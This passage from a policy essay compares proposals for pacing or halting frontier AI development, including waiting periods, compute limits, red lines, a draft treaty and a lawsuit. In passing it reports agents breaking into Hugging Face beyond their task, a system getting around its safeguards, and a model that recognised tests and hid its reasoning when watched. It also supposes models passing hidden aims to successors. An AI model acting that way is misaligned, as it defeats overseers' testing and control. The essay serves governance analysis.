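Only the fourth is strictly a speed limit. The fifth is a conditional limit much like the one OpenAI's leaders proposed on the same day, except that a public agency would set the thresholds. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and that he gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's plan gives none either, but under Amodei's the waiting period could begin while people were still arguing about the values.

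A waiting period also partly solves the measurement problem. An inspector would only need to know when a model finished training and what people and agents did with it afterwards, according to the company's records. This is simpler than calculating how fast the company was improving its models. The inspector would still need access to the company, because satellites cannot collect this information.

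### How a waiting period works

A waiting period starts when a model finishes training. Until it ends, the company may not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can continue that research with the previous model. Its researchers study the new model during this time. Under Anthropic's version of the rule, they may also use it for safety and security work once they have confirmed that it is safe to run internally. When the period ends, the company may use the new model to help develop its successor.

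The wait interrupts a loop in which each model helps build a better one before anyone understands the earlier model. The loop is dangerous partly because of its speed, but also because a model that writes its successor's training code or grades its successor's answers could pass on its own flaws. A model with hidden aims might do so deliberately. If researchers discover the problem only after the model has started this work, they may have to distrust everything it worked on, instead of dealing with one faulty model.

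Anthropic's own 14-day rule and the proposed law differ mainly in length and in how binding they are. Mynavi News reports that Amodei presents the 14 days as a first step towards a speed limit. He calls the company's voluntary measures experiments, according to Diario TI, so Anthropic could drop the rule. The law would impose 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, and only an agency could change the period. Both exempt safety work.

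The exemption makes sense because the wait is meant to let people study the model, but it is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A model that finds errors in training code makes the next training run safer, and probably more effective too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. If the law requires a wait only after a large jump in capability, a company could also avoid the wait entirely by advancing in several small jumps.

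### What a wait adds to a development cycle

How much a wait slows a company depends on what the company can do in the meantime. Suppose a company completes a new model every 120 days. Without a wait, it would use each new model to help develop the next from the first day, and it doesn't make up the lost time elsewhere. If the old model allows research at a fraction f of the speed the new one would allow, a wait of W days adds W × (1 − f) days to the cycle. For the proposed law, 75 days is the middle of the range.

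| Capability research during the wait | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 134 days (12% longer) | 195 days (63% longer) |
| Continues at half speed with the old model | 127 days (6% longer) | 158 days (31% longer) |
| Continues at four-fifths speed with the old model | 123 days (2% longer) | 135 days (13% longer) |

In the top row, a company that would have completed about three models a year completes 2.7 with the short wait and 1.9 with the long one. The bottom row is probably closer to the present. METR's figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's research about 1.8 times as fast, and several models contributed to this, so a single new model is unlikely to double the speed of research. The actual slowdown could be even smaller, because a company that has already started its next training run may lose nothing by waiting.

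The calculation shows that the rule usefully adds little delay while AI contributes little to research, and that the delay rises towards the full length of the wait as AI takes over. Suppose the loop ran away and each model halved the time needed to build the next, from 120 days to 60, then 30, then 15. Without a wait, any number of generations would fit into 240 days. With a 75-day wait, a model could not help to build its successor until 75 days after its own training ended, which allows fewer than five such generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow as many as 26. Anthropic's rule may be useful practice, but 14 days would do very little against the danger Amodei describes. The 60 to 90 days in his proposed law would do considerably more.

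### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, or about a third of the cycle in the example. Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that it was meant to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic will wait longer if security and alignment still fall short in January. The delay is therefore a conditional limit with a minimum length, and Anthropic decides when the condition has been met.

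*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pre-training and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches makes the related complaint that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

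There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market flotation, and Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Mynavi News reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (the running of finished models), to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. According to Diario TI, it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These figures come from Anthropic, and they measure effort rather than how much safer the next model will be. Small-scale research and development continued throughout the delay, so there was still some progress in capability.

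### Preparing to slow down

Many people who want the ability to slow AI down don't want to use it yet. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), took this position and now has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies. They warn that automated research could make AI too capable for people to understand or control. They write that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier as a whole. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

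The letter's signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever added that the effort would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the letter drew much of its support by separating preparation from action. People who disagree about whether the moment has come can still agree that governments should have the means ready, so the 1,386 signatures should not be counted as votes for a waiting period today.

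In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, identify three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They are uncertain about these claims but favour preparations that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated.

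The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, describes four such tools that a single country might use. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists them roughly in order of difficulty, with figures that are only examples.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training. A less drastic rule would require them to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving no more than 5 per cent for anything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so under the proposal they would check whether the company publishes all the code and results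 from its safety research, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to use this compute for capability research if its rivals could read the results.

The other two options are a lag and a risk limit. Under the lag, a company could use a model for AI research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since the model finished training. This is the same idea as Amodei's waiting period, but three to four and a half times as long. If a new generation of models appeared every four months, two more would arrive before the first could begin work. Under the risk limit, outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would cap it at, for example, a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option in principle, because companies could move quickly where they had shown it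 was safe. It is also the hardest to run well, because it depends entirely on subjective estimates.

Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose some form of pacing today with almost no preparation, whereas the employees state in their letter that the tools don't exist. These claims can both be true, because the letter asks for something more precise than an order to stop training. Such an order is already possible, but it is crude and would block the new models people want along with those they fear. Lifland and colleagues spent less than a week on their proposals and call them tentative, but they have published more detail on how a slowdown would work than Amodei or OpenAI.

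### A model of compute, danger and delay

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how much a month of delay improves safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around that unknown. The model follows a frontier laboratory through what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

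Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when a regulator can keep two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, a cap on the danger in any month. The second is a deadline under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might reach it first.

The laboratory's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research, and the remaining 45 per cent serves customers. In simplified form, four equations connect this division to the risk:

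Speed of progress = research productivity of the current AI × √(compute for capability research)

Growth of safety knowledge = productivity of safety research × a multiplier that rises with safety's share of compute

Hazard = (danger of operating the current AI + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

Capability research speeds up with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes it twice as fast. Better AI also speeds it up, tenfold over the whole period for the same compute. Safety research has diminishing returns too. Half of its normal progress needs no dedicated compute, since staff learn from systems already in use, and 20 times its usual compute makes it only 2.7 times as fast. Safety knowledge accumulates, and each additional 0.69 units halves the hazard from every later system.

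The case for pacing depends most on the equation for hazard. Operating a powerful system creates danger that grows with every month of operation, while each step to a more powerful system adds a danger that is the same whether the step takes a week or a year. Slower development therefore increases the danger from operation without reducing the danger from the steps. Only the knowledge gained in the extra time can make up for this. If safety research achieved nothing, permanently restricting capability research to a smaller share of compute would increase the risk.

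### What the two promises require

At the end of the period, operating the AI without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline permits. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

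Seventeen months of pure safety research leave no compute for development, so Gan proposes a more workable plan. The laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development schedule with that delay. After a year its total compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. The laboratory can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario.

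As a result, customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received. In the model, most of that value comes from service after the takeoff period. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of initial learning would be enough to keep the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent, and the loss would fall to 4.1 per cent. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore benefit customers a great deal, because the regulator has to plan for the lowest productivity it can't rule out.

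Gan also compares six rules a government might impose, most of them from the AI Futures Project. Changes in risk are in percentage points.

| Rule | What the laboratory must do | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares to customers and to safety research | Cuts risk by 15 to 71 points across ten versions of the safety technology; raises it by 5.4 if safety research achieves nothing |
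| Pause, with all compute for customers | Do no dedicated capability or safety research | A year's pause at the start cuts risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything |
| Pause with safety research | Move compute from capability research to safety research | Cuts risk by 21 to 68 points across the ten versions |
| Lag | Use only older AI for capability research | Anything from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall; a 16.8-point rise if safety research achieves nothing |
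| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | Causes no delay; leaves risk unchanged if safety research achieves nothing |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the hazard would pass the cap | Anything from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |

The simulated lag is the closest match to Amodei's waiting period, and it does poorly. It slows research most when capability has recently grown fastest, which is near the end, so the laboratory spends its extra months operating the most dangerous systems. The lag is very long, at 21 months, and a shorter one would do less harm and less good. But the result still suggests that a wait is worth much more if the company moves people and compute into safety research at the same time. Amodei's proposal doesn't require that, although Anthropic has done some of it voluntarily.

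Even a pause in which nobody learns anything has a small benefit, because compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later rushes through the dangerous levels and spends less time at each. Gan warns that this depends on the danger of each step rising only in proportion to speed. If rushing is more dangerous than that, the pause could do harm instead.

The benefit of a pause also depends on when it starts. In the main scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a laboratory gains most by learning early, while its AI is still fairly safe to operate. Pausing for a year at the start, moving research compute to safety, and then following the original schedule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. The best time to start the pause moves to the tenth month if safety research becomes three times as productive on more advanced AI and half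 of what researchers learned earlier goes out of date. Amodei's remark that current models are a gold mine for safety research is a reason to take that version of the scenario seriously.

### The assumptions behind the results

The figures depend on magnitudes that Gan openly describes as judgments, not estimates. The 75 per cent risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a strict system of risk assessment reduces the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates from this that a month of safety research, at the usual share of compute, must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The simulation therefore isn't evidence that safety research works, because it starts from someone's opinion that it does.

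Others put the initial risk much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates between 5 and 10 per cent. If the initial risk is lower and the ceiling is lowered to match, safety research still has to be just as productive.

Several other assumptions favour the plan to learn first: that knowledge about early systems keeps its full value for later ones, that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and that the laboratory obeys the regulator. If half the early knowledge became obsolete, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than the main scenario assumes. The regulator must also be able to measure the hazard, which nobody can do at present. Even a ceiling on the hazard can allow a large total risk. Gan's ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for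 each of three companies, and if all three stayed at it for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent.

On Gan's figures, a six-week pause at the start, with safety research at its usual level and the original schedule repeated afterwards, would reduce the risk from 75 to about 71 per cent. Moving the idle research compute to safety research would reduce it to about 66 per cent. These calculations come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that a delay as long as Anthropic's would have to be followed by many more to reduce the risk substantially.

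### Whether slower would be safe enough

In his response of 2 December to the November essay, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never backs up his assertion that careful developers can make the risks very small. Amodei's position depends on good engineering and moderate caution being enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he sees no explanation of why the same should hold for superintelligence. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect Amodei to notice in time.

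Some supporters of pacing share this doubt. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, not the one or two Amodei speaks of. If Lifland is right, the lead over China is far too short to allow this, and a slowdown in one country can only be a beginning. Gan's arithmetic has the same implication if safety research is half as productive as the main scenario assumes, because no timetable within the deadline would then keep the danger below the ceiling.

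The best reply is that, to make the case for slowing down, Amodei only has to show that careful development is safer than the present pace, not that it is safe. Someone who expects alignment to take ten years has more reason to want the first extra year than someone who expects it to take two. Amodei's proposed law would also let an agency extend the waiting period or block a model altogether, even if he didn't notice that he was wrong.

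I think this reply is a sound argument against going faster, but it doesn't justify resuming development when the wait is over. For that, an agency would need evidence that the time had been used well, and neither Amodei nor anyone else has specified what evidence would be enough. Researchers could take a known failure, such as agents attacking systems outside their assigned task, count how often it occurs before and after several months of safety work, and check whether the improvement lasts in the next, more capable model. If it does, each delay makes later models safer. If researchers have to start again with every model, an extra year or two will help much less than Amodei hopes.

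## Fixed prohibitions and calls for a halt

Supporters of fixed prohibitions think that some AI systems should never be built, or not until researchers know far more, whereas conditional limits and waiting periods both end with a developer building the next system. They argue that people usually make dangerous technologies safe by learning from accidents, but that an AI system that permanently escaped human control would allow no second attempt. Nobody knows at what level of capability such an escape becomes possible, so a developer who advances step by step may discover that level only by passing it. Waiting keeps the choice open, since people could still build the system in 20 years.

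The force of this argument depends on the size of the risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They add that governments already take strict measures against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or expects clear warnings first, has much less reason to agree.

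Some people who accept the argument want a short list of red lines and would let all other development continue, while others want development towards superintelligence to stop.

### The Beijing red lines

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 belonged to a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five lines:

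- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve this and help with it.
- None should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

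Three of the five lines specify what a system must not "be able to" do, so a system breaches them by having the ability, even if it never uses it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the damage was probably too small to count as a serious loss, but a regulator applying the Beijing line would still have to ask how much damage the agents could have done.

The scientists would require developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, perhaps through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Governments would register the largest training runs and models, and countries whose rules didn't meet a common standard would lose access to global markets.

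### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

A ban can restrict what people do with AI, or it can require developers to ensure that their system never behaves in a certain way, whoever instructs it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, illustrates the difference with surveillance. A law on uses might restrict how people operate AI-based video cameras, while a ban on behaviour would forbid an AI agent to spy through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request.

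The two kinds of ban also take effect at different times. The law usually punishes a prohibited use after it happens. For prohibited behaviours, Russell and his co-authors favour adding design requirements that apply before release, especially where the harm would be severe, since a fine cannot undo irreversible harm. Some dangers need both kinds of ban. With biological weapons, for example, the law must prohibit people from using AI to make them and also require developers to build systems that refuse to help.

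Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) bases red lines on human rights and reserves them for systems whose purpose is inherently harmful, such as social scoring, where no safeguard is sufficient. A conditional limit would make no sense for these systems, because a better-engineered social scoring system would only do the same harm more efficiently.

### The Global Call and its deadline

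The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including Pachocki, who evidently sees no conflict between red lines and the conditional limit he proposed a year later. The organisers endorse no particular list. Their examples include limits on how AI is used, such as a ban on letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and on how it behaves, such as a ban on developing systems that people can't immediately shut down.

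Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers' own timetable was more modest than their demand, and had governments only opening treaty negotiations, or inviting them, by the end of 2026. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, where one co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, called the risks very real but said governments should not "stop the innovation" (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The next dialogue will be in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines and asked "where is the action?" (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

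Two weeks later, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and a possible new UN institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States and China did not sign it. In November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year, a period that would end almost 11 months after the campaign's deadline.

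### What developers would have to prove

Even with an agreed list of prohibitions, developers would still have to show that they comply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, concludes that for many systems based on large language models they "probably" can't. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output, and if someone could, they would probably find that the model does cross a red line. A low average error rate isn't enough either, because hostile users search for the few inputs that defeat a safeguard. The commentary concludes that developers should start again on the design. It argues that nuclear regulators require operators to prove a very low chance of failure, whether or not the operators yet know how to achieve it.

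Taken literally, this would turn a short list into something close to a halt. If no company can supply the proof for a large language model, no company may build a new one, and the "other development" would have to be of a different kind. If regulators accepted good test results instead, frontier development would continue, but the red line would work much like the conditional limits that OpenAI's leaders propose, with the same doubts about models that behave well only during tests.

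### "No self-improvement without human approval"

Russell and his co-authors want a red line to be clear, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. They admit that some popular candidates fail these tests. For example, what counts as useful advice on weapons depends on what the user already knows. A ban on self-improvement looks more promising, because *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* finds that copying or improving a system involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is harder to define. The commentary tentatively defines it as an action that makes a system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, which could cover an agent that installs a useful program.

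A law could forbid any AI system to start a training run for itself or a successor unless a named employee has approved the run. An inspector could check compliance against the company's records. But Anthropic could have doubled its pace of improvement without breaking such a law, since its staff told METR that they use models mainly as assistants. The law would be meant to stop AI from advancing faster than people can understand it, but AI could still do so even if every run were approved. One approval might cover 5,000 experiments over three months, with a model deciding which results to keep. A model could also become more capable without any training, by writing itself better tools.

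A broader law might forbid AI systems from contributing in any way to more capable ones. It would cover the danger, but it would also ban a model from correcting a typo in training code or helping to design a data centre's cooling. Every frontier company would be in breach as soon as the law took effect. Regulators would have to overlook most breaches, and companies couldn't know in advance which ones would be punished.

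The published versions fall between these extremes, and small differences in wording greatly change what they prohibit. The Beijing scientists required human approval "and assistance", so a company could not authorise AI to do the research alone. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* requires only authorisation, which would allow this. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) rules out designing systems that can "autonomously self-improve" and makes no exception for approval. The automated AI researcher that Pachocki wants to build could therefore be lawful under one version and forbidden under another.

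The commentary on the OECD's site suggests settling the clear cases first, then narrowing the grey area between them. An engineer who reads a line of code suggested by a model before adding it to the training program clearly complies, while a model that trains a successor on computers nobody knows it is using clearly does not. For cases in between, the law could limit how much compute one approval covers and require the approver to explain in writing what the model changed and why it worked. If the company's staff couldn't write the explanation, the work would stop.

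That version targets the danger much more directly, but regulators would have to judge the explanations and revise the cap as methods improved. It would be a standard of supervision and would lack the simplicity that makes a red line attractive. The absolute ban would still be useful in the extreme case where no person knows what the system is doing.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The ban would stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support for it. More than 800 people had signed by the day of the launch, according to The Nation's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge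 halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures. On his reading it resembles a conditional limit, but different people would decide whether a company could proceed. OpenAI's plan would let a company proceed once it demonstrated sufficient safeguards, whereas under the statement it would also have to convince scientists outside the industry, and the public could still refuse.

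The statement sets no test for either condition. Scientists may struggle to agree on the safety of something nobody has built, and the statement doesn't define how much dissent would prevent a consensus. Public support is easier to measure, but the results depend on the question asked. In the institute's American poll, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone outside the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, including people who may want only modest rules.

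Nobody can confirm that a system is superintelligent until it exists, so a law to prevent superintelligence would need to prohibit something governments can measure earlier.

### The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, chose to limit training compute. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes limiting training compute, because tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would start with the United States and China and aim to include every country.

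| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with approved methods and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited above 10²³ operations |
| Operating a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
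| Running existing models | Allowed |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would pose little danger at first. The danger would grow if research continued, because better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the same cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in less than three months. After a little more than four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could also produce such a model.

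Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Another remedy, proposed in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), is to lower the compute limit as methods improve. If methods kept improving, the limit would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

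The threshold is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the compute the treaty would allow. Exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other safe applications could permit larger runs. People could also keep using the models they already have, which would preserve much of AI's present value but assumes those models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could do much of AI research itself, governments would also have to control how people use it. METR's finding that AI has already accelerated Anthropic's research suggests this point is much closer than it was in 2025. A treaty signed in 2027 might have to restrict the strongest existing models too.

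The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for governments to act. On 12 November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' central claim, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, is that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. The plaintiffs add that the risk could grow as companies rely on AI to develop AI. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating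 a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

The plaintiffs want an immediate order barring each of the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, a report for The Epoch Times (Athrappully, 2026). A judge could issue such an order without defining superintelligence, but would still have to decide whether a new model that is better at mathematics and worse at hacking counts as "more capable". The order would also leave other developers free to overtake the five companies. Much of the complaint consists of warnings by the companies' own executives. These show that the defendants take the danger seriously, but they are weaker evidence that the next model will cause harm.

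Eight American states suing OpenAI have asked courts for a narrower prohibition, which would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this would have to define self-improvement and would face all the difficulties described above.

### Lost benefits and defiance

Critics object that a halt gives up the benefits of better AI and rewards whoever ignores it. Supporters reply to the first objection that people mostly want tools for particular jobs. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, contrasts AI for science and medicine with systems meant to replace people. The reply is partly right, since a model can read medical scans without being able to write its successor's code. But the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a general model, and nobody knows how many future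 treatments would also come from general models. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up beneficial capabilities, but they accept this because the alternative might be extinction.

A halt might also deprive safety researchers of the advanced models they need, including models that could do alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early models able to do this research may also be misaligned, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The strength of the objection depends largely on how much researchers can learn from existing models. Amodei thinks they can learn a great deal. If he is right, a halt of a few years is easier to justify than one of several decades.

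Scher and colleagues agree that a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their treaty therefore relies on inspections, export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort on disrupting a rogue project. They also argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including its builder. That gives a government that shares their estimate of the danger a good reason not to cheat, but one that puts the risk at 1 per cent and expects lasting dominance if it succeeds may be more tempted to cheat once its rivals have stopped.

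The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some encouragement, since states destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under it. But four countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues compare the creation of even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a halt would have to prevent every case, which the nuclear treaty has not done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in place could let a country that abandoned their proposed treaty move quickly, and that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might delay it by a decade or more. But dismantling the chips would also remove the computers that run today's models, and so most of the benefits the treaty is meant to preserve.

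## The case against limiting development now

Opponents of limits object that a halt would require people to give up better AI because of a danger nobody has measured. They say that milder limits, such as a threshold or a waiting period, also delay things people want, and that supporters can't show how much danger these limits remove. Most opponents don't claim that AI is harmless. They think governments should handle harms through ordinary law and help society withstand them, and should restrict development only when someone can say fairly precisely what the restriction would prevent.

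### Innovation by default

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues for "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality*, an essay critical of the idea, summarises it as letting developers build and release what they like without asking first, while the government enforces existing law and helps industry agree on voluntary standards.

Under the precautionary principle, nobody may release a new technology until they have shown that its harms stay below a set level. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) that this suits medicines better than AI, because a drug company knows whom a drug might harm and has tested which doses are safe. AI developers don't know everything their models can do, and other people build on those models in ways the developers never see. In her view, a regulator who has to guess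 at the harms will block some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones, while the public feels protected.

Howell gives the example of an early law that required a man to walk in front of a motor car with a flag. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag, so they were unprepared when the flags disappeared and the cars sped up. Early AI law has a similar history. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models. Three years later, these models were regulators' main concern.

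Howell would rely more on laws that courts and agencies can apply after something goes wrong, such as negligence and product liability laws. She also cites Stanford researchers' count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, which is tiny compared with how many times people used AI that year.

Her approach assumes that harm shows up while it is still small and that a court can put it right. The July attack on Hugging Face partly fits this, because the damage was limited and outsiders investigated it. But two months later another OpenAI system got around its safeguards. A low count of incidents is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, since a power station can run for 30 years before its first accident. Courts also could not compensate anyone for a permanent loss of human control, as they can for a damaged network.

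Howell adds that developers have their own reasons to test, because releasing something harmful hurts them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) replies that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win its customers and researchers. Tests are also becoming less informative, which makes it harder to deal with harms as they appear. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

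### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that ordinary policy should be enough for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species and compare it with electricity and the internet, which both transformed the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

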